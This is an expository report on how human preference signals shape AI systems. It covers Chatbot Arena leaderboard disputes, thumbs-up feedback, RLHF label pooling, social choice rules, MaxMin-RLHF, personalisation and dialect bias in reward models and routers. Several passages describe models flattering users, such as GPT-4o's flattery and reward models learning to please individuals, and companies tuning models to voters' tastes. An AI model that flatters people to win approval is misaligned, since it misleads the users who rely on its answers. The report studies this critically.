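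Companies also differ in how much voting data they can learn from. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. The organisers disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models and put the share at 40.9%. Much of this dispute is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. Adding these to the open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to the organisers' figure.

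To test how useful the Arena data are for training, the team trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of them. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The organisers pointed out that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and that a language model judges the answers, so the result doesn't show a similar gain in human votes. The same training brought limited benefits on other tasks, which suggests that the model had mainly learned to handle the kinds of prompts that Arena attracts.

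Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and the organisers were defending their own leaderboard. The organisers said a policy published in March 2024 let any company test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. But the same policy still helps a company that can afford to train 27 versions more than a laboratory that can train only one.

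Singh and colleagues called for the site to publish every test result and to limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, the organisers planned instead to mark its score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. That would remove much of the effect of luck but would not stop companies from tuning models to voters' tastes.

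These problems can affect routers in different ways. RouteLLM grouped models by their Arena ranking, so an inflated score could put a model in too high a group. Prompt-to-Leaderboard learned from individual votes and would be less affected by selective publication. But Arena showed some models far more often than others. A model with 400 votes has a margin of error about five times as large as one with 10,000, so a router may fail to choose it for prompts it handles well.

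### What people's reactions leave out

People click or vote soon after reading an answer, when they can tell whether it was quick, pleasant and confident. They may discover only weeks later that the business plan it gave them was bad. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further, concluding that preference leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. That conclusion is too broad for Arena votes, because the largest Prompt-to-Leaderboard router, which was trained on them, also chose models well for questions with checkable answers.

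The people who react may not represent everyone who got an answer. Suppose 1,000 people receive a flattering response. For 900 of them it is slightly worse than a frank one, and 2% of this group click thumbs-down. The other 100 love it, and half of them click thumbs-up. The developer sees 50 positive clicks and 18 negative ones, an approval rate of 74%, even though a frank response would have been slightly better for 90% of the people.

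Combining signals makes it harder to find the cause of a change. An Arena score can reflect a mix of general quality, luck and tuning to voters' tastes. In the GPT-4o example, removing any one of the three changes would have let the frank answer win again by 0.5 points. Each change would therefore seem to be the cause, although none could have caused the problem alone. A developer can find this out with four tests, one of all three changes together and one with each change left out.

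### Why developers still need these signals

Without users' reactions, developers would have to rely on their own tests, which missed GPT-4o's flattery. User feedback helped reveal the problem within two days of the full release. OpenAI still describes thumbs data as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In March 2026 it credited user feedback for an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced unnecessary warnings and dead ends, faults that benchmarks don't always detect.

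Arena votes have a similar advantage over fixed tests because people keep asking new questions. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend repairing the leaderboard rather than closing it.

The risk depends on how a developer uses a reaction. A thumbs-down can prompt someone to read the conversation and find the fault, in which case a mistaken click wastes only a few minutes. If the developer uses the same click as a reward in training, it changes the model without anyone checking whether it was justified. Developers could also wait a week and ask a random sample of users whether an answer turned out well. This would produce far fewer responses than a thumbs button, but it would include people who seldom click and give users time to discover mistakes.

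## Whose preferences should the system follow when groups disagree?

People want different things, so their reactions could conflict even if every user reacted to every answer honestly and after careful thought. A system that gives everyone the same answer then has to favour some people over others.

Take two groups of users, one with 80% of the people and one with 20%, and two possible responses.

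| Response | Value to the 80% group | Value to the 20% group | Average value | Value to the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A is the choice under a rule that maximises average value, and B is the choice under a rule that maximises the value to the worst-off group. Better data would not settle which rule to use, because both are applied to the same numbers.

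### What pooling does to a minority's labels

In ordinary RLHF, a developer pools everyone's labels and trains one reward model on them. The reward model receives the prompt and the responses, but not information about who chose between them. If 80% of people prefer response A to response B, and people always choose the response they value more, 80% of the labels favour A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gives A a score 1.39 higher than B's, and training then moves the answering model towards A for everyone. The minority's labels reduce this gap but don't reverse it.

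If the majority valued A at only 0.61, the average would favour B by 0.60 to 0.49, but the gap would be the same because a label records which response a person preferred, not by how much. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, illustrate the harm with a chatbot that advises school pupils on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but some low-income students never learn how they could afford college.

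Pooling labels loses less information about the strength of preferences when people choose inconsistently. If people in the majority value A at 0.61 and B at 0.60, they are almost indifferent, and under the Bradley–Terry formula they would choose A only 50.2% of the time. The minority would choose B 65% of the time, so 53% of the pooled labels would favour B.

With more than two responses, pooling people's preferences doesn't always favour the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with enough labels on randomly chosen pairs, a reward model ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons each wins against the others. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. B wins an average of 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so the reward model ranks B first even though most people prefer A.

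| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, even though 60% of people prefer A to both alternatives. Without C, A would win, so the result can depend on which other responses the developer included. This scoring method also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% group claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

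*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) measured how a group's size affects a reward model trained on pooled labels. The study used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of labellers with conflicting preferences and varied their relative sizes. The table shows how often the reward model predicted each group's choices correctly.

| Ratio of first group to second | First group | Second group |
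|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At 10:1, the reward model predicted the minority's preferences less accurately than a coin toss, which would be right 50% of the time. Most of the drop in accuracy had already occurred at 2:1. Chakraborty and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the mismatch between the pooled reward model and a group's own preferences. This limit rises as the group gets smaller or its preferences more distinctive, and collecting more labels in the same proportions does not remove it.

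A developer can at least find out where people disagree, although this doesn't settle whose preferences to follow. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a spread of possible scores for each response. A wide spread is meant to indicate conflict in the labels themselves, whereas disagreement between the models in an ensemble can mean that they lack evidence. On a dataset that mixed labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, the method identified responses on which the two aims conflicted.

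### Who supplied the preferences, and how much they disagreed

Two datasets show how much real people disagree. One is PRISM, the source of the South African president example, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). Its participants were 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries. The US and UK samples roughly match census data on age, gender and ethnicity, but the dataset as a whole leans towards white, Western and educated people.

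Participants held six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values and two on a controversial topic. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The models' rankings depended on who rated them. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and LLaMA-7b ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia. People also disagreed when they asked the same thing, so their choice of topics did not explain all the differences.

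Kirk and colleagues then used real ratings to simulate letting a small group choose one model for everyone. They drew 100 people at random, found the model those people rated highest on average, and checked how well it suited others. When only men chose, other people tended to get a model they liked less. A group of 100 white people appeared to choose better for the US population on average than a representative group did, but non-white people were worse off.

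No model was the favorite of a majority. In the US sample, even the most popular model had a 45% chance of being rated best when it appeared with three others chosen at random, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

People can only express a preference among the responses they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, gives the example of someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want a reply that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. If the model only writes secular replies, the preference labels cannot show that anyone wanted a reply that affirmed their faith.

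The team surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. Many of the choices contrasted traditional with secular values, or an emphasis on security with one on self-expression. Most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but every country had substantial numbers of people who leaned each way. The team also gave the prompts to 21 language models, whose answers in English were almost all secular and favoured self-expression. Only 41% of people's preference scores fell within the range of those answers.

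Drawing several responses separately from the same model added little variety in values. On average, only 15% of sets of four included a response with traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasised security. When the team asked one model to write four responses together that represented diverse values, these shares rose to 60% and 53%. Models trained on the more varied sets beat their starting versions at expressing a chosen value about 70–90% of the time, compared with roughly half the time after training on ordinary sets. GPT-4o both labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so the experiment shows what models can learn from more varied options but doesn't measure how much people like the trained models.

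Zhang and colleagues used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators from the same five countries, 66% of them in languages other than English. At least ten people compared responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can separate disagreement about a response from differences in what people ask. Developers who use the dataset still have to decide whose preferences to follow when annotators disagree.

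### Majority rule and other ways to count votes

Majority rule is simple to justify because it gives every person the same vote, does not require measuring how strongly anyone feels, and, when there are two responses to choose from, leaves the fewest people with the one they like less. A developer can also explain it in a sentence.

The main objection to majority rule is that the same people may lose every time. If the 80% group and the 20% group disagree on 100 questions, the smaller group loses on all of them. *Social choice theory*, the study of rules for turning individual preferences into a collective decision, offers alternatives. One is to pick a person at random for each question and follow that person's preference, which would give the smaller group its way on about 20 of the 100. The larger group would get the response it likes less on those questions, including some where it may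 care more than the smaller group does.

Majority rule can also fail to produce a winner. Suppose three groups of equal size rank responses A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so each response loses to another. The 18th-century philosopher Condorcet described this paradox, and the economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that no rule based only on rankings can satisfy certain basic conditions for efficiency and fairness when there are three or more options. A developer who uses such a rule therefore has to decide which condition to give up.

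AI researchers already use several rules for combining preferences. Kirk and colleagues ranked the models in PRISM with a method related to Google's PageRank. It ranks models by how much time someone would spend on each if they kept moving from one to another, favouring models that often beat the current one. A win over a strong model therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* instead trains an answering model whose responses win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any alternative. In the three-way cycle, that model would give each response a third of the time.

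Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compared Nash learning with RLHF and DPO by their *distortion*, which is the best possible average value divided by the average value that a method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the value they could have had. The results depend on s, a measure of how consistently people choose the response they value more. When s is large, Nash learning has a distortion of about s/2, the lowest that any method can guarantee from choices alone. RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least about s even without a KL penalty. With the penalty, their distortion can grow exponentially with s or have no limit, depending on how the developer selects the pairs of responses that people compare.

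These are worst cases, so they don't show how much value ordinary users lose. Distortion also measures only average value. In the opening example, response A has the best possible distortion, 1, even though it gives the minority nothing.

### Using response times to measure strength of preference

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. A rule can avoid it by also using information about how strongly people hold their preferences, if that strength can be compared between people. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proposes getting this information from how long people take to choose.

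The *drift-diffusion model*, a standard model from psychology, describes how people choose between two responses, A and B, and how long they take. While a person compares the responses, a running total of evidence starts at zero and moves at random, with a drift v equal to A's value minus B's. The person chooses A when the total reaches a threshold b, and B when it reaches −b. If response times are ignored, the model gives the Bradley–Terry formula, with a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2bv)) for A. The model also predicts that people with stronger preferences choose faster.

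Suppose the threshold is 1, the 80% group slightly prefers A (v = 0.5) and the 20% group strongly prefers B (v = −4). The average difference is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.4, so B has the higher average value. Yet 58% of the choices favour A. Response times provide the missing information about preference strength, because the larger group takes 0.92 units of time on average and the smaller group only 0.25.

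Echenique and colleagues derived a weight for each response time. With a threshold of 1, a choice made after 0.25 units counts 3.0 times, one made after 0.5 units counts once, and one made after a full unit counts 0.16 times. Choices for A are positive and choices for B are negative. They proved that the average of these weighted choices approaches the true average difference for any mix of people, even if each person is anonymous and chooses only once. The threshold can be estimated from the same response times.

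They tested the method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. Their target was the average of the preferences estimated separately for each person. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the direction of the new method's estimate was within about 4 degrees of the target, while the usual method's was off by 6 or 7. The usual method was already fairly accurate on these data, so the gain was small.

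Chatbot responses would be a harder test because people need time to read two long answers before comparing them, and the basic model assumes that everyone has the same threshold. A slow reader, or someone working in a second language, could look indifferent when they are not. If those people belong mostly to one group, the correction could reduce that group's influence. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for reading time and different thresholds, but standard preference datasets don't include response times yet.

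Even perfect timing would reveal only the average preference. In the opening example, it would correctly recommend A.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues designed MaxMin-RLHF to choose B. The method has to discover the groups first, because preference datasets seldom record which labellers think alike:

1. The developer sets the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
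2. A program assigns each labeller to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices.
3. Each reward model trains on the labels of the people assigned to it, and the program repeats the assignment until the groups settle.
4. At each step of the answering model's training, the program finds the group whose reward model gives the current responses the lowest average score. PPO then updates the answering model to raise that group's score.

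In one experiment, 80% of the labels favoured film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF made GPT-2 write positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This conflict was easy to resolve because one review can satisfy both groups, whereas Response B leaves the majority 0.4 worse off.

The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three pairs of conflicting preferences, again using GPT-4 to simulate the labellers. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging from each group's point of view, preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

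| Training | First pair of groups, % | Second pair, % | Third pair, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 and 60.0 | 54.5 and 56.0 | 57.8 and 55.6 |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0 and 52.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 55.9 and 52.6 |
| One reward model, groups at 10:1 | 55.1 and 45.1 | 54.0 and 46.0 | 56.0 and 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF did better for both groups in every pair. The fairest comparison is with the single reward model trained on equal groups, because the data used to infer the groups was also split equally between them. Against that model, the gains ranged from 0.8 to 8 points. The test had only 50 prompts, so each prompt accounts for 2 points and most of these gains could be due to chance.

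The case for this rule is that no group has to accept a very bad result so that others can have a slightly better one. The rule also ignores group sizes, so recruiting too few people from one group doesn't automatically reduce that group's influence, as long as there are enough labels to learn what the group wants.

The rule can leave everyone else much worse off. Suppose A is worth 1.0 to 99% of people and 0.49 to the remaining 1%, while B is worth 0.5 to everybody. The rule selects B, so 99% of people lose half the value they would have had from A, while the rest gain only 0.01. The rule also protects any group with distinctive preferences, including one that wants insults or dangerous instructions, so the developer still has to decide which groups deserve protection.

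The rule is also harder to apply than an average because reward scores have no natural zero. Adding the same amount to all of one group's scores would not change which response has the highest average, but it could make the other group look worst off. The developer therefore needs a defensible way to put the groups' scores on a common scale, and preference pairs alone don't provide one.

### Learning what each person wants

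Personalisation avoids the choice between A and B by giving A to the larger group and B to the smaller one. The average value rises to 0.92, higher than either response achieves alone, and nobody gets less than 0.6. PRISM also supports personalisation, because it found that for most people, even the most popular model was not their favourite.

A *personalised reward model* scores a response for a particular user. Few people can state their preference weights, so the system infers them from their choices. A common design learns a few shared reward models from everyone's labels, then combines them with different weights for each user. LoRe (low-rank reward modeling), a 2025 method, is one example. Learning the shared models takes many labels, but a new user only has to make enough choices to determine a few weights.

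Suppose 80% of users prefer detailed answers and 20% prefer short ones, and that people choose their preferred kind 80% of the time. A new user has a 20% chance of preferring short answers. If that person chooses a short answer, the probability rises to 50%. It reaches 80% after a second short choice and 94% after a third.

The clustering step in MaxMin-RLHF is a simple version of this, and it sorted all the users correctly after four rounds. But GPT-4 simulated those users by following one of two sets of instructions. Real people are harder to sort into types, and the same person may want detailed answers about medicine and brief ones about everything else. The amount of data per person also limits what a system can learn. The median participant made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment, far more than most chatbot users would volunteer.

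Until the system has learned about a new user, its best guess is what most people want. Users with minority preferences therefore get the majority's answers at first, and must do more work than others to get good ones. Those who rarely give feedback may keep getting the majority's answers.

A more basic objection to personalisation is that satisfying each person may not be good for them or for others. Kirk and colleagues point out that some people want chatbots that seem human, despite evidence that this can harm them. A reward model trained on one person's reactions could also learn to flatter that person, with no other users' labels to correct it. Some answers can't be personalised at all. For example, a chatbot that writes a notice for a whole school must use one wording, even if the parents would prefer different ones.

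### Including several views in one system

A system can represent several views when one answer must serve everybody or when the user wants to understand the disagreement. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a multi-model system that does this without retraining the large model that answers the user. Smaller *community models*, each trained further on texts from a particular community, comment on the user's question, and the large model uses their comments in one of three ways.

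- **Covering several views.** The large model receives all the comments and summarises them in one answer. The paper calls this *Overton pluralism*, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable.
- **Following a chosen view.** The user or developer specifies a value or a group, such as supporters of a political party. The large model picks the comment that fits it best and bases its answer on that comment.
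- **Matching a population.** The large model answers a multiple-choice question once with each comment, and the system averages the resulting probabilities by the size of each community. If three communities make up 40%, 30% and 30% of a population, and their comments lead to probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 for "yes", the result is 0.57.

The main version has six community models with 7 billion parameters each, trained on text from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news outlets and social media. The tests used four datasets. Value Kaleidoscope lists the values at stake in everyday situations, OpinionQA contains US opinion surveys, MoralChoice contains moral dilemmas, and GlobalOpinionQA contains surveys from many countries.

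Across the models tested, the system covered 68.5% more of the relevant values on average. The table gives other results with ChatGPT as the large model. The distance in the last row is the gap between the model's probabilities and a country's survey answers, where zero is a perfect match.

| Test | ChatGPT alone | ChatGPT told to reflect diverse views | With community models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a situation by a given value, % correct | 60.0 | 65.9 | 73.0 |
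| Predicting a US group's most common answer, % correct | 53.1 | 48.9 | 56.4 |
| Distance from national survey answers | 0.435 | 0.390 | 0.316 |

The third mode worked even better with versions of the models trained without RLHF or similar methods. For ChatGPT, the distance fell to 0.274. This suggests that preference training had made the model's answers more uniform than people's.

The choice of communities affected who benefited. The average improvement on the survey test was 25.8% for the United States and 9.3% for Nigeria, which is unsurprising because most of the community models' texts were American. With one version of LLaMA2, the match for Nigeria got worse. Adding a model trained on texts about African culture reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7% without retraining the large model. This ability to fill a gap later is the best argument for the modular design, since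 a developer using pooled labels would have to collect new labels and train again.

Later results are less favourable. In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) tested the system on health questions, such as whether to refuse a vaccination. Eight preference-trained models covered an average of 20% of the relevant values when given the community models' comments, 26% on their own, and 30% when told to include diverse views. The instruction did better than the community models in all eight cases. Without preference training, the community models did better than the instruction in two of eight cases.

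Human judges also preferred the simple instruction more often than the community models. The third mode did better, and was sometimes the best method for matching a population's answers. Shetty and colleagues conclude that the comments left out many views about health. They had used the original community models, which were trained on texts about politics and culture, so models trained on health discussions might do better. But a developer would have to build those models for every subject, whereas an instruction takes almost no work to write.

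The large model can also drop what a community has contributed. In the original tests, the final answers reflected only 51.2% of the community models' comments, and about a third of the sentences in those answers came from none of the comments. *Modular Pluralism* also warns that a poorly chosen set of communities could reinforce stereotypes. A model trained on a community's news and social media may reproduce the views of its loudest members, whom the community would not necessarily choose to speak for it.

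Presenting several views, even when done well, does not suit every question. It may help someone deciding whether to donate a kidney, but a person who asks whether a medicine is safe with alcohol needs the correct answer. A system that treats every question as a matter of opinion would present false claims alongside true ones. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) removes the need for community models by training one small model to present several perspectives itself. The developer must still decide which questions need more than one perspective.

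## How is equity tested, and what have the tests found?

When a question has one correct answer, such as whether a medicine is safe with alcohol, a fair system gives that answer to everyone, however they phrase the question. This is easier to test than whether a system balances people's preferences fairly, because testers can count each group's correct answers. It is harder to give the groups equally difficult questions and to find out which of the system's models causes a gap in accuracy.

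### Gaps, worst groups and matched prompts

The *accuracy gap* is the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy for the worst-served group. Neither measure is enough by itself, as three imaginary systems show. Group A makes up 90% of users and group B 10%.

| System | Group A, % correct | Group B, % correct | Average user | Gap | Worst group |
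|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 60 | 87.0 | 30 | 60 |
| Second | 84 | 72 | 82.8 | 12 | 72 |
| Third | 62 | 60 | 61.8 | 2 | 60 |

The first system has the best average, the second serves its worst-served group best, and the third has the smallest gap between groups. But the third system's gap is small because it serves group A badly, which doesn't benefit any group.

A gap between groups may also arise because they ask different questions. If one group asks about cooking and another about tax law, almost any model will make more mistakes for the second. Testers therefore use *matched prompts*, which ask the same question and differ in one respect, such as the dialect or a sentence about who the user is.

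Matched prompts also make it easier to rule out chance. Say a model answers the same 200 questions in standard English and in another dialect. It gets 100 right in both and 60 wrong in both, so those 160 show no difference between the dialects. Of the other 40, it gets 30 right only in standard English and 10 right only in the other dialect. A fair coin tossed 40 times would split at least this unevenly about once in 450 tries, so the gap is unlikely to be luck. Most of the dialect studies use this method, known as McNemar's test.

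Many equity tests concern African American English, which some researchers call African American Language or African American Vernacular English. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (late 2024), Lin, Mao and colleagues hired 13 speakers to rewrite 1,216 code, mathematics, logic and planning problems in the dialect. The models' average accuracy fell from 59.7% on the standard versions to 52.9% on the rewritten ones. Accuracy fell from 83.2% to 71.6% for GPT-4o and from 89.2% to 86.6% for the reasoning model o1.

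Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.5, on a modified version of the same problems and still found a gap in every model family. Yang also found that a separate language model rated sentences in the two dialects as nearly identical in meaning, so a loss of meaning is unlikely to explain the mistakes.

Hiring people to rewrite prompts in a dialect is slow, so many testers use programs that apply grammatical rules instead. When Lin and colleagues added features of the dialect automatically, accuracy fell less than it did with the speakers' own versions. Rule-based tests may therefore understate the gap. They could also overstate it if the rules produce sentences that no speaker would write.

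### Why each model needs its own test

A system can look fair as a whole even when the models in it are not. Suppose a strong model answers 80% of questions correctly in standard English and 70% in a dialect, while a weak model answers 60% and 50% correctly. The router sends half of the standard English questions and all of the dialect questions to the strong model. Both groups then get 70% correct answers, although each model is ten points less accurate on the dialect. If the developer later switches to a router that sends half of each group's questions to the strong model, accuracy on the dialect falls to 60%.

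Testing a system's parts also shows developers what to fix. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that bias in a final answer can come from the model's original training, from the reward model or from the reinforcement learning that uses it. A developer who sees only the answer can't tell which of these to change.

The whole system still needs to be tested, because a fault in one part may not affect the response the user sees. For example, a reward model that misjudges dialect does little damage in best-of-n sampling if all the drafts it chooses from are good.

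### Reward models and African American English

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models that had done well on RewardBench. They used that benchmark's examples except those involving programming, since translation could break the code. Each of the 1,843 examples has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. A program translated all three texts into African American English with ten rules for grammar and ten for spellings that reflect pronunciation. A reward model that handles both dialects well should score the same response higher in each.

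All 17 models chose the better response less often in African American English. The drop averaged 4 percentage points, ranged from 1 to 7, and was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, a reward model preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred a response containing a PIN when the prompt was changed to "What my partner iPhone PIN?".

The team then compared the scores of the same response in the two dialects. Every model scored the standard version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. Results were mixed for text written by people. The team had 2,365 social media posts and other texts in African American English, each paired with a version in standard English. Six models scored the standard versions higher, nine scored the African American English versions higher, and two showed no clear difference.

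The models may therefore have been reacting partly to awkward machine translation. The human-written texts were also an unusual test, because most were tweets and the models scored them without a prompt. Mire and colleagues call for pairs of prompts and responses written by speakers of the dialect, which would avoid these problems.

A third test kept the prompt in African American English and varied only the dialect of the response. All 17 models scored replies in standard English higher, so training an answering model on their scores would teach it to reply in standard English. It isn't clear that users would mind. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The drop in accuracy is stronger evidence of harm, since nobody benefits from a reward model that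 picks the worse answer.

A later study by Yang found that reward models gave higher scores to single words found only in African American English than to words found only in standard English. On full reasoning problems, however, the models tended to penalise the dialect, by an amount that varied with the task and the model. A developer therefore can't assume that a result for one reward model, or one kind of text, applies to another.

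### When a lower score does no harm

Some tests compare average scores instead of accuracy, and these are harder to interpret. Song and colleagues argue that matched prompts miss part of the problem because real groups ask different questions. They tested eight reward models on 2,000 paper abstracts from each of eight academic fields, treating each field's experts as an occupational group. Each prompt asked for an abstract with a given title, and the response was the abstract the experts had written. The team reasoned that if all the abstracts are equally good, a fair reward model should give each field the same average score.

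In every model, at least 23 of the 28 possible pairs of fields had significantly different average scores. These differences may not affect anyone. Bradley–Terry training, best-of-n and GRPO all compare responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 points to every response about physics would not change the outcome. The extra points matter only when a developer compares scores across prompts, for example by keeping the highest-scoring tenth of all responses for further training.

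The same problem undermines the team's conclusion that better reward models are fairer. That conclusion relies on a measure that divides the largest gap between fields by the overall average score. If two fields average 1 and 2, the result is 67%. Adding 10 to every score lowers it to 9% without changing any preferences. The top-ranked model on RewardBench was the second most uneven of the eight by another of the team's measures, which compares differences between fields with the variation within them.

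*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested models on stereotypes and found, in contrast, that a model's benchmark rank did not predict its bias about gender or occupation. The leading models avoided racial and religious stereotypes but preferred responses with gender and occupational ones, and the two tendencies cancelled out in the overall score. The models that avoided stereotypes most strongly even chose irrelevant responses over coherent stereotypical ones. A model can therefore get a good overall bias score despite favoring some stereotypes, or by avoiding a topic instead of answering the question.

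Scores can also change with what the prompt reveals about the user. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer 127 questions without any information about the user. They then gave each answer to three reward models, with or without a description of the user's psychological state. "Distressed" users were anxious and wanted reassurance, while "driven" users were focused on achievement. The table shows how many standard deviations the average score moved from the score with no description.

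| Reward model | Distressed user | Driven user |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-8B | +0.76 | +0.31 |
| DeBERTa | −1.08 | −1.11 |
| Skywork-8B | −1.12 | −1.02 |

The answers were identical in every condition, so any change in the scores came entirely from the descriptions of the users. DeBERTa and Skywork lowered their scores almost as much for driven users as for distressed ones, so their scores seem to depend mainly on whether a description is present. Only ArmoRM's scores differed greatly between the two kinds of user. Harry and colleagues instead emphasise that one model favours distressed users and another penalises them.

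The team concludes that training with ArmoRM would lead a model to prioritise vulnerable users and training with Skywork would do the opposite. This doesn't follow from average scores, for the same reason as with the abstracts. If a description lowers the score of every answer equally, the same answer still scores highest. The experiment would need at least two answers to each question to show whether a description changes which one scores highest.

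Such a change might even be desirable. Harry and colleagues want answering models to reassure anxious users, but they also want reward models to score an answer without regard to the user. A reward model that ignores anxiety can't reward an answer for reassuring an anxious user. Someone has to decide which facts about a user should matter. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) gives the example of an educational chatbot whose advice may depend on a pupil's age but should not depend on gender.

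### A router that treats short questions as easy

Reward models affect people mostly through training, but a router directly determines who gets the better model. *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing* (Koul, 2026) tested whether a router treats different ways of writing English equally.

The study used simple routers that estimate how complex a question is. Koul measured a reference set of standard English texts and divided the measurements into three roughly equal bands. The lowest band goes to a weak model, the middle band to a medium one and the highest to a strong one. Each router used one of four signals:

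- The number of tokens in the text.
- The depth of its grammatical structure, meaning how many layers of words depend on other words.
- The Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the school year needed to read a text from the length of its words and sentences.
- The Gunning fog index, a similar measure that counts long words.

The choice of tier depends only on the text, so Koul could study it without running any language models. The main data were 37,704 sentences written by English learners, each paired with a corrected version. The length-based router sent the learner's original to a weaker tier than the corrected version 1,272 times and to a stronger tier 474 times. According to Koul, learners tend to leave out small words such as articles and prepositions, which makes their sentences shorter.

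The other three signals more often sent the original to a stronger tier than to a weaker one. With the Flesch–Kincaid grade, the original went to a stronger tier 2,194 times and to a weaker one 1,147 times, because mistakes and missing punctuation made the sentences look more complex. Whether a learner gets a weaker or a stronger model therefore depends on which signal the developer chose.

The length effect is clear in direction but modest in size. About 95% of the pairs went to the same tier, and moves to a weaker tier outnumbered moves to a stronger one by 2.1% of all pairs. Koul also tested 988 pairs by native speakers as a control. Of these, 20 moved down and seven moved up, a difference of 1.3%. Corrections seem to lengthen native speakers' sentences too, so only part of the effect is specific to learners.

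A second test used 279 short factual questions. A program had translated each one into African American English and Indian English, and Claude Opus had checked that the meaning stayed the same. The length-based router moved 68 of the African American English versions to a weaker tier and 42 to a stronger one. For Indian English, the numbers were 101 and 34. These shares are much larger than in the learner data because the questions are all about the same length, so dropping one word often moves a question into a different length band. If the middle band starts at eight tokens, for example, an eight-token question that loses "did" falls into the lowest band.

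### Separating the router's effect from the models' bias

A weaker tier matters only if it leads to worse answers. Koul therefore separated two possible causes of a gap by asking what would have happened if the router had ignored the dialect.

Suppose a system correctly answers 50% of questions asked in standard English. It would correctly answer 44% of the same questions in dialect if the router sent each one to the same tier as its standard version, but it answers only 41% correctly in the tiers the router chooses. Of the 9-point gap, 6 points are *model bias*, because they remain when the tier stays the same, and the other 3 are *routing harm*, because they come from the router's choice of tier.

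To measure model bias, Koul had all three models answer every version of the 279 questions. The table shows the share of answers that contained the correct fact.

| Model | Standard English | African American English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (weak) | 0.197 | 0.190 | 0.179 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (medium) | 0.319 | 0.323 | 0.258 |
| Claude Opus (strong) | 0.602 | 0.523 | 0.484 |

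Claude's two drops and the medium model's drop on Indian English are statistically significant. Claude answered about 22 fewer questions correctly in African American English and 33 fewer in Indian English. The drop in percentage points grows with a model's ability, and Koul concludes that the bias does too. But a weaker model has fewer correct answers to lose, and on Indian English the medium model and Claude both lost about a fifth of theirs.

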